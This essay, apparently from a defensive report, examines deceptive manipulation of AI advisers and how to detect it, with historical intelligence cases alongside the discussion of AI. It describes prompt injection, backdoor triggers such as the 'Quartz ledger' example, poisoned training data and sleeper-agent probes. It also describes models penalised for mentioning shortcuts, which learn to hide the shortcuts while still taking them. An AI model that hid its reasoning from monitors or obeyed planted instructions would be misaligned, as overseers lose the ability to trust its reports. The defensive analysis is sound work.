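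The main academic reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers even though they flagged a claim as disinformation. In the paper's own test, chatbots supported a false claim in 21 of 416 answers and cited a Pravda site in 34. Only four of those 34 answers cited it to support a falsehood. The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had not covered. The paper calls such gaps data voids and argues that they explain the results better than grooming does.

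NewsGuard has run further tests, including one of only Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes that test. NewsGuard also worked with the American broadcaster NPR, which published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Test | Design | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 claims spread by the network | 33% |
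| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude only, 20 typical questions on 10 pro-Kremlin claims | 15% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | about 25% |

These percentages do not form a trend, because each team chose different claims and defined failure differently. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Claude's 15 per cent is three answers out of 20. In one, Claude confirmed that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a fake video with its logo. Meta's chatbot made the same mistake in NPR's test, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR also found that chatbots failed less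 often than search engines, so people who switch from search engines to chatbots may be no worse off.

The two explanations conflict less than the dispute suggests, because grooming is an attempt to exploit data voids. If the network deliberately writes about topics that nobody else covers, its pages will appear mainly in answers to narrow questions, the pattern that the academic study took as evidence against grooming. The study's researchers concede that some voids may be created on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting voids.

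Whether the network works through search or through training matters more. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, this shows that it found the page in a search. It doesn't show that the network changed what the model learned, and none of the four tests was designed to establish that. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that at least one developer has still filtered the network's sites out of its training data as a precaution. This would not stop a finished model from finding the same sites on the web.

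The low failure rate in the academic study is reassuring for ordinary users, who seldom ask very specific questions on poorly covered topics. Intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions. A question about a laboratory in a small Armenian town, for example, is much closer to those for which the chatbots cited Pravda than a question about how the war is going. The failure rate may therefore understate the risk to analysts, who would suffer most from a wrong answer.

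### Instructions hidden in inputs

A language model receives the user's request and the material to be analysed as one sequence of text. An attacker can exploit this by putting an instruction, such as to leave a certain unit out of the summary, in a document, web page or message that the model will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker needs to control only one piece of the input, and the attack may change only one answer to one user.

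A planted report makes a false statement that somebody could check, but a hidden instruction can change how the system treats all its other input. The resulting summary can then omit the most important point even though every sentence in it is true. Attackers can also combine hidden instructions with a backdoor. In one test, Hu and colleagues placed the trigger in material such as a chat message or log entry beside an innocent request. For 10.5 per cent of requests, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

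The instruction stays in the document, but a human reader may not see it because a file can contain text that does not show on the screen. An archive will preserve the evidence if it keeps exactly what the model received, but may lose it if it keeps only an image of the page.

The closest historical match, though a loose one, is a planted document that contains a forged order. A clerk who found an order addressed to his own headquarters inside an enemy letter would not carry it out, because he knows which papers come from his superiors. Developers try to train models to make the same distinction, but models still get it wrong.

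### A loyalty built in at the developer

An employee of the developer may already have permission to change the training data, the weights or the standing instructions. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. He thinks that recruiting an engineer on the other side would be the hardest and riskiest method, but also the most likely to succeed. He offers no case in which this has happened, but an adversary could reason the same way about American developers.

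An insider can slant the advice for every customer or for only one. He may leave evidence in the records of who changed each file and who approved the change, unless he can alter those records too. Counterintelligence officers could also look for the usual signs of spying, such as unexplained money or unreported contacts.

The developer could also be the adversary. The nearest public example involves open censorship rather than a hidden loyalty. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested seven Chinese chatbots on false claims that favour China. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western chatbots. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. In intelligence terms, this is closer to denial than deception, and the user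 can at least see that he has received no answer. A developer who wanted to hide a slant would be much harder to catch, because he would also write the documentation and run the tests.

An engineer who tampers with an AI advice system resembles an analyst recruited by the enemy, but his change affects everyone who uses the system and remains in effect after he leaves. The analyst slants only his own reports, which colleagues can dispute, and the damage largely stops when he is arrested.

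### Cases involving states

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". He bases this partly on the Pravda network and three other cases. In 2016, users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it. A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In 2023, researchers showed how an attacker could slip material into training data through Wikipedia and through LAION, a public collection of images.

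Of these four cases, only Pravda involves a state. Two are demonstrations by researchers, and Tay's users were members of the public. The work on Chinese state media adds a second state, though that effect may be a by-product of domestic propaganda. Both concern public chatbots, not systems that advise commanders. The lack of a known military case is weak evidence of safety, since victims might not notice a successful manipulation and would have reasons to keep quiet if they did.

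Hershkovitz also warns of "dormant poisoning", in which a state plants a manipulation in peacetime and it has no effect until a crisis. The experiments with triggers show that something like this is technically possible, but it is still conjecture that states have done it to one another's military systems.

### A running example

Conti's Lieber Institute article mentions a logistics tool that an enemy manipulates so that it gives critical supplies a low priority. Suppose that twelve headquarters in one theatre of war share such a tool. Each week they enter 1,000 supply requests, and because trucks and aircraft are scarce, the tool recommends delaying 100 of them. Forty of the 1,000 requests are for air-defence missiles and their spare parts. The unaltered tool would recommend delaying four of those, but an adversary preparing an air attack has altered it to recommend delaying ten.

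Holding back missiles and parts makes room for other cargo, so the total number of delays stays at 100. Delays among the other 960 requests fall from 96 to 90, and most users get slightly better service. Each of the ten delays to missiles and parts comes with a true reason, such as a damaged bridge or a shortage of drivers, but the same reasons applied to other requests that the tool let through. Over eight weeks, 48 more shipments of missiles and parts arrive late than would have otherwise.

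The adversary could have manipulated the tool's advice in several ways. A contractor could have slipped examples into the fine-tuning data. Someone could have edited a maintenance bulletin that the tool looks up, so that the batteries seem to need fewer spares. A supplier's document could contain a hidden instruction, or an engineer could have changed how the tool ranks requests. Poisoned web text is the least likely cause, because the adversary would have had to guess long in advance which model the tool would use and how.

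The officers would see the same ten delays in every case. Investigators would have to check the contractor's examples, the edit history of the bulletin, the stored text of the supplier's document and the log of software changes. They might also find that the tool was using an outdated table of missile consumption, which could produce ten delays a week without any adversary.

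## Noticing anomalies

Nobody will search a contractor's files or the edit history of a maintenance bulletin until someone suspects that the tool is giving bad advice. That suspicion often begins with an anomaly, an observation that does not fit an honest source or an undisturbed situation. An officer might notice that missile parts keep arriving late, or that an agent never makes the small mistakes other agents make.

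### Why deceptions leave traces

Whaley came to believe that every deception leaves anomalies behind, as did R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry during the Second World War. Porter, in *Toward practical cyber counter deception*, credits them with this rule: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection."

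A deceiver has to hide something real and show something false in its place, and Whaley reasoned that each creates at least one incongruity. Suppose a general secretly moves a tank division north and leaves rubber dummies in the south. The dummies stand in mud for a week without leaving tracks, while a quiet northern sector starts using ten times as much fuel. Either clue could expose the deception, so the general has to suppress both.

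Whaley took many of his ideas from stage magicians. In his scheme, a deceiver can hide something by making it invisible, disguising it or confusing the observer, and can show something false by imitating, inventing or drawing attention elsewhere. He thought invisibility combined with imitation was more likely to succeed than confusion combined with diversion. He and J. Busby later developed these ideas into congruity theory. Stech and Elsässer, who built counterdeception software at the American research organisation MITRE, use the theory in *Midway Revisited* (2004) to judge which ways of collecting information are likely to reveal anomalies.

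The rule that deceptions leave clues is hard to test, because whenever a target misses a deception, a believer can say that the clues were there and nobody looked hard enough. The rule is also less useful than it seems, because the target may be unable to reach the clue. German officers could not visit the harbours of south-east England in 1944 to check whether the landing craft were real. When a deceiver selects which true reports to pass on, the clue is in the reports that the target never receives.

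Officers who look for physical deception assume that a fake will be imperfect, since a perfect dummy tank would cost about as much as a real one. Porter objects that this assumption fails for digital files, which can be copied exactly for almost nothing. Porter suspects that long experience with physical deception may even make analysts worse at spotting deception online, and advises them to ask how large and well organised a group the operation would have needed. Whaley had hoped that computers would alert analysts to suspicious patterns. Porter answers that network intrusion detection software now does this widely, yet states still deceive each other successfully online.

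This objection is strongest when an item is examined on its own. A perfectly forged file can still turn up on the wrong server or a day too early. Anyone who manipulates an AI adviser must also change its advice at some point for the manipulation to serve its purpose. The changed advice is an anomaly, at least in principle, but it may appear only once, in a critical decision.

### Averages, spread and skew

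According to Stech and Elsässer, Jones advised analysts to compare suspicious data with normal data by looking at the average, but also at the variance (how widely the figures spread) and the skew (whether the extreme figures lie mostly on one side).

A German listening post counting the radio messages of a real enemy division might record 150, 160, 170, 170, 180, 180, 190, 190, 200 and 410 messages over ten days, the last on a day when the division moved. The average is 200. Operators simulating the division from a script could easily match that average by sending between 195 and 205 messages every day, but their traffic would vary far too little. More careful operators might spread their daily totals evenly between 80 and 320. The average and the spread would then be about right, but the skew would be wrong, because a real division has many fairly quiet days and an occasional very busy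 one.

Jones also told analysts to examine the same data at finer and coarser resolution. Hourly data might show that the imitated traffic starts too punctually, and three months of data might show that it never pauses for the unit to move. All these comparisons require records of normal traffic, preferably from before the enemy had any reason to stage it. Jones also recommended comparing several channels and provoking the enemy into revealing more, but his statistical checks need only good records and someone with time to read them.

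### Ten years of satellite images

The US Air Force had such records of the underground Soviet command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, which looked like research facilities from above. Bruce credits the posts' discovery to the Air Force's Special Studies Group, which studied Soviet camouflage and deception that might protect military targets from American planners.

In the early 1980s the group's analysts compared ten years of images of the sites, looking for changes over time and for features that did not fit the sites' apparent purpose. They persisted and eventually established what the sites were for. The discovery suggested that the Soviet leadership was preparing for a nuclear conflict lasting longer than a single exchange, and it drew the attention of the Reagan White House and the Pentagon officials who planned nuclear targeting.

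Comparing images over time exposed the underground work, though Bruce does not list the changes that revealed it. Presumably the builders could make a site look like a laboratory in any one image, but could not dig, ventilate and supply a large underground complex for a decade without doing things that no laboratory needs to do.

The case supports Whaley's rule, since the clues existed and the analysts found them, but the disguise lasted for some three decades after construction began. For part of that time, the United States already held images that would later help to expose it. Nobody knows how many other disguised sites the same method would have missed.

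### The Channel breakout

In February 1942 the British expected three German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, to leave Brest for Germany. The Admiralty predicted that they would come through the Channel and pass Dover in the dark. Instead, the ships sailed late on 11 February so that they would pass Dover in daylight. A submarine and several patrol aircraft were watching for them but missed them because of chance timing and faulty equipment.

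The Germans were also jamming the coastal radar, but British operators blamed the interference on atmospheric conditions. According to the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022), the Germans had started jamming at low power early in the month and slowly increased it to disguise the source, so the operators had no reason to raise the alarm on any single day.

This is the usual version of the story, but accounts differ on the details. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says the noise rose over three days, while the US Army says the jamming recurred at the same hour every day. The German documents quoted in *Unternehmen Cerberus*, an online history of the operation, fit neither version well. On 5 February the German naval command in the west told the air force that the British recognised jamming as soon as anyone switched it on. The naval command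 wanted the jamming in the Dover Strait to begin abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, on the Normandy coast, unless the British had spotted them sooner. The air force agreed the next day.

Other German units may still have been jamming at low power in the preceding days. But the naval planners evidently did not rely on British operators ignoring the interference, so the gradual build-up of jamming may have mattered less than later writers have assumed.

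The ships came within radar range at about eight in the morning on 12 February. Only one radar, a new set on the cliffs above Dover, followed them steadily through the jamming. Its crew reported contacts moving north-east at 25 knots, which the British first identified as aircraft on air-sea rescue work.

Later that morning Squadron Leader Bill Igoe came on duty as senior controller at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London. He knew that the German ships might sail any day, and that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for an aircraft, but about right for a battleship. Igoe telephoned a warning to his group headquarters and sent up two Spitfires, whose pilots reported a flotilla of enemy ships. Two other pilots, over the area on a different mission, recognised two of the battleships and reported them after landing at 11:09.

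The guns at Dover opened fire just after noon, with little effect. Six Swordfish torpedo bombers attacked the German ships and none returned. The ships got home. The RAF thinks more attacks would have been possible if Igoe's superiors had given his warning the priority it deserved, but does not claim that these attacks would have stopped the ships.

### Missing a clue and explaining it away

Stech and Elsässer distinguish two early mistakes in handling anomalies. Analysts may miss an anomaly, or they may notice it but attribute it to a gap in collection or an error in processing. American analysts apparently made the first mistake for years with the Soviet bunkers. In 1942 the British mostly made the second. They noticed the interference and the 25-knot contacts but had an innocent explanation for each.

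More surveillance can help with the first mistake but may do little for the second. Igoe had no better radar data than his colleagues, but he asked what the innocent explanation would imply and saw that contacts moving at 25 knots were too slow to be rescue aircraft. Radar operators could have tested the atmospheric explanation in the same way, by asking whether stations facing away from France also had interference, or whether the interference came at more regular times than weather would cause.

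It also helps to ask whether the oddities form a pattern. Stech and Elsässer call a fault in one source "local", such as fog in front of a camera, a broken sensor, or an agent who invents reports for more money, and an adversary's coordinated deception "global". Fog and a smokescreen may look identical in one image. But local faults are unlikely to keep misleading in the same direction across different events, dates and sensors, as a coordinated deception must. Bad reception and strange contacts on the same morning, when everyone was expecting a breakout, should have worried the British more than either alone.

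Simultaneous errors in the same direction are weaker evidence of an adversary when they come from AI advisers. If twelve headquarters use the same software, an ordinary bug will mislead all twelve in the same direction at once, much as an adversary would.

A staff that compared each day's jamming only with the previous day's would miss a gradual increase, whether or not the Germans used one. Jamming that grew by 5 per cent a day would double in about two weeks, although each daily increase might be smaller than the normal variation. American analysts risked the same error before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when they compared each day's reports with the previous day's. A staff can avoid this error by also comparing each day with a fixed period in the past.

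### Outliers in training data

A developer who searches training data for unusual documents to find poisoned ones is following Jones's advice. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that contained gibberish, and a program that measures how predictable text is would probably have flagged many of them. Poisoned documents written in ordinary prose would be harder to catch.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested scanners on the prompts that users send to a model, not on training data. A scanner for gibberish caught 70 per cent of the prompts in which the trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet, but only 4 to 6 per cent of those in which the trigger was an inserted word. It raised no false alarms on clean prompts. Two scanners designed to find hidden instructions caught almost nothing.

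The amount of clean text makes poisoned documents harder to find. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. If those documents were of average length, there were about 156 million documents in total. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would flag about 16,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could delete every flagged document and lose almost no training text, but an investigator who wanted to know whether anyone had attacked the model would have to read them all.

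Slanted text may not be unusual. A planted comment that praises Boeing, for example, looks like thousands of sincere ones. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same web page from different dates, which is what the Air Force did with its images. The comparison finds what somebody has added, even if the addition looks natural.

### Changes in the advice

Officers can also watch the advice itself. In the logistics example, an adversary altered a tool so that it delayed ten instead of four of the 40 weekly requests for air-defence missiles and parts. How easily the staff would notice this depends on how they count the delays.

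| What the staff counts | Unaltered tool | Altered tool |
|---|---|---|
| All delays, all headquarters, one week | 100 | 100 |
| Missile and parts delays, one headquarters, one week | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |
| Missile and parts delays, all headquarters, one week | 4 | 10 |
| Missile and parts delays, all headquarters, eight weeks | 32 | 80 |

The change would not show in the overall total, which combines all types of request, or in the weekly figure for a single headquarters, which in most weeks would include one such delay or none whether or not anyone had altered the tool. Only somebody who separates the requests by type and pools them across the theatre would see it. Unless a particular officer has that job, all twelve staffs could keep good records and still miss the change.

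Suppose that there are 40 requests a week for each type of cargo, and that each request normally has an independent 10 per cent chance of delay. Ten or more requests for a given type would then be delayed in about one week in 200. A staff that tracked 25 types would see such a week in one of them about every two months, and might reasonably ignore it. Twenty or more delays for one type in a given fortnight would be much less likely, with a chance of about one in 11,000. But real delays are not independent. One damaged bridge holds up everything that has to cross it, so bad fortnights happen more often than this calculation implies.

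Unusually low variance can also be a sign of manipulation. If bad roads had raised the true rate of delay to ten a week, the weekly count would mostly fall between about seven and 13. If an adversary had set the tool to delay exactly ten a week, the count would be ten every week. The adversary could hide this by adding some random variation.

These counts can show that something has changed, but not why. An outdated table of missile consumption could also raise the number of delays to ten, and officers who find such a table may stop looking for other causes too soon.

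### Scanning a model for backdoors

Counting works only when the manipulation is already affecting the advice, and a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito, if the phrase "Quartz ledger" came first. Without the phrase, it answered about 88 per cent of questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added, so a staff could have studied its ordinary answers at length without finding the backdoor.

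Investigators therefore look for backdoors in the model itself. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme for this purpose, called TrojAI, in 2019 and began the work in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and cannot inspect the training data.

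TrojAI's teams developed two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the investigator has a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

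A single detection rate for the whole programme would mean little, because a detector that worked on image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues describe the traditional methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

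Microsoft has since made progress on part of the problem with its 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, which relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training examples. The scanner gets the model to produce text and searches it for recurring phrases that might be triggers. It then ranks these phrases by how they affect the model's output and its attention, a measure of how strongly the model connects each word to the others. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of an older language model, attention concentrated heavily on the trigger words but looked normal when the trigger was absent. The scanner therefore has to find a candidate phrase before it can use this sign.

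*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

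These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still produce no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

The scanner also works only if the model reproduces its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption by generating 512 short texts, without any prompt, from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one text related to the backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a trigger scanner extracted the right phrase from one publicly released model in 288 of 510 configurations. It recovered nothing from two other models whose backdoors worked every time. Training had rewarded those two models only for the answers and not for predicting the prompts, so they may never have memorised the trigger.

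The most worrying result in *Localize-and-Detect* concerns 18 models that had learned from poisoned examples to give biased output on a particular kind of task, without needing a trigger. The scanner, which was designed to detect triggers, flagged none of them, and their median score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. Yet fragments of the biased content appeared in the text the scanner extracted from all 18. This matters a good deal for AI advisers, because the altered logistics tool also delays missile parts every week without needing a secret phrase.

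Comparing models may work better here. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores the difference between a suspect model and a second one, which made the single Harry Potter text stand out from the other 511. When the method was applied to Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest difference was on politically sensitive Chinese topics, which the researchers take as a sign of deliberate censorship. The method might also detect a slant on a topic, if the second model does not share that slant.

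### Probes that read internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise a particular state in these activations. Before anyone acts on the model's answer, an investigator can use a probe to check whether the model is about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes have detected when experimental "sleeper agent" models were about to act against their users. Given a random case of imminent misbehaviour and a random normal case, the probes rated the first as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time. Some probes did this although their training examples contained no hint of the trigger, which is encouraging because a defender would not know the trigger either.

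*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activity into separate components and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. They also compared triggered prompts with translation requests to check that these components were not just detecting a change of language. The components that recognised the trigger did not always control the model's response, so a defender who finds them may not have found a way to disable the backdoor.

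Both results come from backdoors that the researchers installed themselves, so they knew which cases to test. A score of 99 per cent is also different from a false-alarm rate, which depends on how suspicious a case must be before the probe raises an alarm. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 50 clean prompts to set a detector threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of normal cases. On further clean prompts to models without a backdoor, the detector flagged between 5.2 and 7.6 per cent. At those rates, the twelve headquarters with 1,000 requests a week would get between 52 and 76 false alarms every week, and the likelihood that any given alarm was real would depend on how rare manipulation is.

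A probe also has to run while the trigger is present, so it needs to keep running whenever the model is in use. A clean result in a trial before purchase means little if nobody used the trigger. Headquarters that rent access to a commercial model usually cannot read its activations and have to rely on the developer to do so.

### No clean baseline

Staff can only recognize an anomaly if they know what is normal, and they may have no trustworthy record of that. If an adversary altered a logistics tool before anyone installed it, its users may think ten delays a week is normal because they have never seen fewer. For comparison, they would need records from the system it replaced or from a period when people made the same decisions by hand. A headquarters could obtain such records by running the old method alongside the new one for a few months, though few would want to pay for both.

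The baseline may also contain unintentional faults. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading patterns from their data. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows include grass. An enemy can exploit such a weakness without having planted it, so finding one shows that the model is vulnerable, but not that anyone has tampered with it.

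War also changes what is normal. In the first week of an air campaign, requests for missiles would rise, roads would close, and almost every count would differ from its peacetime average. An adversary who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to wait until then to use it, because its effects would be harder to notice.

Gradual change is hard to detect even when the early records are clean. Suppose the adversary raises the weekly number of missile and parts delays by one every four weeks. By the third month the tool delays seven a week, which an unaltered tool would match or exceed in about one week in ten. An officer who compares this month with last month sees an increase of only one delay a week. Software that continually updates its baseline from recent weeks would treat the increase as normal and report nothing.

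A running total works better. Each week the officer subtracts the expected four from the count and adds the difference to the total. If the tool were unaltered, the total would fluctuate around zero and seldom exceed 13 after twelve weeks, whereas the altered tool would bring it to about 24, enough to justify an inquiry well before the delays reached ten a week. But the officer would have to keep using the original figure of four, and over several months of fighting someone is bound to suggest, perhaps correctly, that it is out of date.

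### Removing the sign and keeping the conduct

People can also remove a useful clue by training a model not to show it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers can sometimes see from it that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. If a developer penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to leave out the mention and still take the shortcut.

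The model would probably mention shortcuts less often in its reasoning, but it could still be taking as many as before. Anyone monitoring the reasoning might then mistakenly conclude that the model's conduct had improved.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid it either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning one it took. The model could therefore learn to hide shortcuts without any intention to deceive. Similarly, an intelligence service that dismissed every agent whose reports were suspiciously regular could be left with its honest agents and any controlled ones whose handlers had learned to vary the reports.

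When a developer finds a telltale phrase in a poisoned model's output, the safer response is to find and remove the examples that taught the model the phrase, then train a fresh copy without them. Only training the existing model to stop producing the phrase could leave the model's slant in place and remove the easiest way to detect it.

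## Checking against independent channels

An officer who has no clean record of what a source normally reports can still check that source against another. German analysts on the Eastern Front caught most Soviet radio deception this way. The second source must be independent, with its own errors, and the enemy must not have compromised it too.

### Jones's lemma

R. V. Jones observed that a counterfeit is much easier to detect when someone examines it through several channels at once. Telephone hoaxes are easy because the caller only has to imitate a voice. The CIA's *Deception Maxims* turns this observation into a two-part rule called Jones's lemma. Deception gets harder as the number of channels open to the target grows. But within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

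Jones gave the example of the metal foil strips that Allied bombers dropped to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The strips worked best when the defenders relied only on radar, and on a single frequency, because a strip gives a strong echo only at wavelengths that suit its length. A radar on a very different frequency would have picked up much less of the foil, and someone listening for engines would not have heard it at all.

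Jones's other example was the naval mine, which a minesweeper tries to deceive. A mine that reacts only to magnetism will explode harmlessly if the sweeper tows an electric cable that imitates a ship's magnetic field. The most successful mines exploded only when they detected a magnetic field, the sound of a ship and the change in water pressure under a hull at the same time. Jones remarked that a decoy able to produce all three would be very like a ship.

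A made-up example shows why both parts of the lemma hold. Suppose a deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of faking any one channel convincingly. His chance of faking five is only 33 per cent. If he succeeds, though, the target has five reports that agree. Suppose each report is four times as probable when the story is true as when it is false. An analyst who thinks the reports are independent will multiply the five ratios together and get a likelihood ratio of 1,024. If one man wrote all five, the correct ratio is still about four, because together they are worth about as much as a single report.

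An analyst therefore gains little from counting channels unless he also knows who controls them.

### Agents who confirmed one another

German intelligence had several agents in Britain during the Second World War and could compare their reports. This was sound practice, but the British security service, MI5, had caught or turned practically all of the agents. Britain's Twenty Committee coordinated what they told the Germans, so a German officer who checked one agent's report against another's was comparing two texts that the British had approved.

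The most productive of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He invented 27 sub-agents, so the Germans thought that reports written by Pujol and his MI5 case officer came from people all over the country. Pujol and Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer known as Brutus, reported separately on the same imaginary army group in south-east England. Allied signallers simulated the group's radio traffic, so intercepted signals seemed to confirm the agents' reports independently.

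The British seldom gave one agent the whole story. They had one agent report a shoulder badge and another a troop movement, and left German analysts to combine the reports. An analyst who works out a conclusion from scattered reports will probably trust it more than if he had read it in a single message, and feel that he has already tested it.

Photographs of the ports could have been a better check, since an agent's case officer could not fabricate them. But by 1944 German aircraft could make few reconnaissance flights over southern England, and the Allies had put out dummy landing craft to mislead any that got through. The Germans had also already expected a landing at the Pas de Calais before the agents encouraged them to, so an independent report might not have changed their minds.

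### Curveball

Sources can also appear independent when nobody has arranged it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Their main source was an Iraqi code-named Curveball, who had asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. The Senate intelligence committee and a commission appointed by President Bush investigated the case. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) collects the public record for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington.

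Curveball talked to the German intelligence service, which passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA shared it with the CIA, which could not question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Only one American official met him before the war.

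In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers. *Case Study*, the presidential commission's chapter on Iraq, records that they concluded Iraq had biological weapons and mobile production plants. The estimate attributed the claim about the plants to multiple sources. The agencies had about 100 reports from Curveball, one report each from two other people, and material from a defector they had judged a fabricator months earlier. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness account of the plants "has been corroborated by other sources".

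Several people assumed that Curveball's story had been corroborated elsewhere. A CIA division chief said that a German official had privately warned him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but did not think it very important, because he took it for granted that other reporting supported the story, when almost none did.

In December 2002 a CIA analyst and an operations officer argued about what the supporting evidence proved. The analyst thought the source Curveball was reliable because his information was detailed and technically accurate, and another source had confirmed it. The operations officer replied that the confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he could have learned some of the details from published material.

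Her objection applies to any attempt at corroboration, because a second source tests only the claims it could have contradicted. If a man invents what happened inside a real building, photographs will confirm his description of its shape, its location and perhaps the colour of its doors, and analysts may then trust the rest of his account.

One independent channel, imagery, contradicted Curveball. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that images of the site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. The check was useful, but analysts set the discrepancy aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible, and suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence.

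Even physical evidence did not settle the matter at once. In May 2003 the CIA and DIA announced that trailers found in Iraq were mobile weapons laboratories. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed this within days and, as Prados notes, was right. People who already believed Iraq had mobile laboratories had taken the trailers as confirmation.

The official findings treat Curveball as a fabricator and do not show that a foreign state directed him. The case is therefore of little help in learning how to detect an enemy's deception, but it shows how one man's account can look like several sources after passing through enough offices. Analysts could have avoided this by tracing every report back to the person who first made the claim and counting those people instead of the reports.

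### How advisers fail together

Suppose that a staff consults three advisers, each of which gives a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. Now suppose that they all read one shared source, and that there is a 2 per cent chance on any question that an enemy has poisoned it and misled all three. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the formula for this kind of shared failure:

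chance that all fail = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance of the shared failure, *a* is each adviser's failure rate when there is no shared failure, and *n* is the number of advisers. For three advisers the sum is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times the rate for independent errors.

| Advisers | All wrong, independent errors | All wrong, 2% chance of shared poisoning |
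|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

Adding a fourth adviser reduces the chance of joint failure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even a hundred advisers could not bring it below 2 per cent. Halving the chance that the shared source is poisoned would reduce the chance of joint failure to 1.1 per cent with only three advisers. A staff that can fund only one improvement should therefore protect or replace the shared source.

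The shared source also makes agreement weaker evidence. If the question has only two possible answers and all three advisers agree, they are wrong about one time in 730 if their errors are independent, but one time in 35 if they share the poisoned source. An officer who did not know about the source would be far too confident in their answer.

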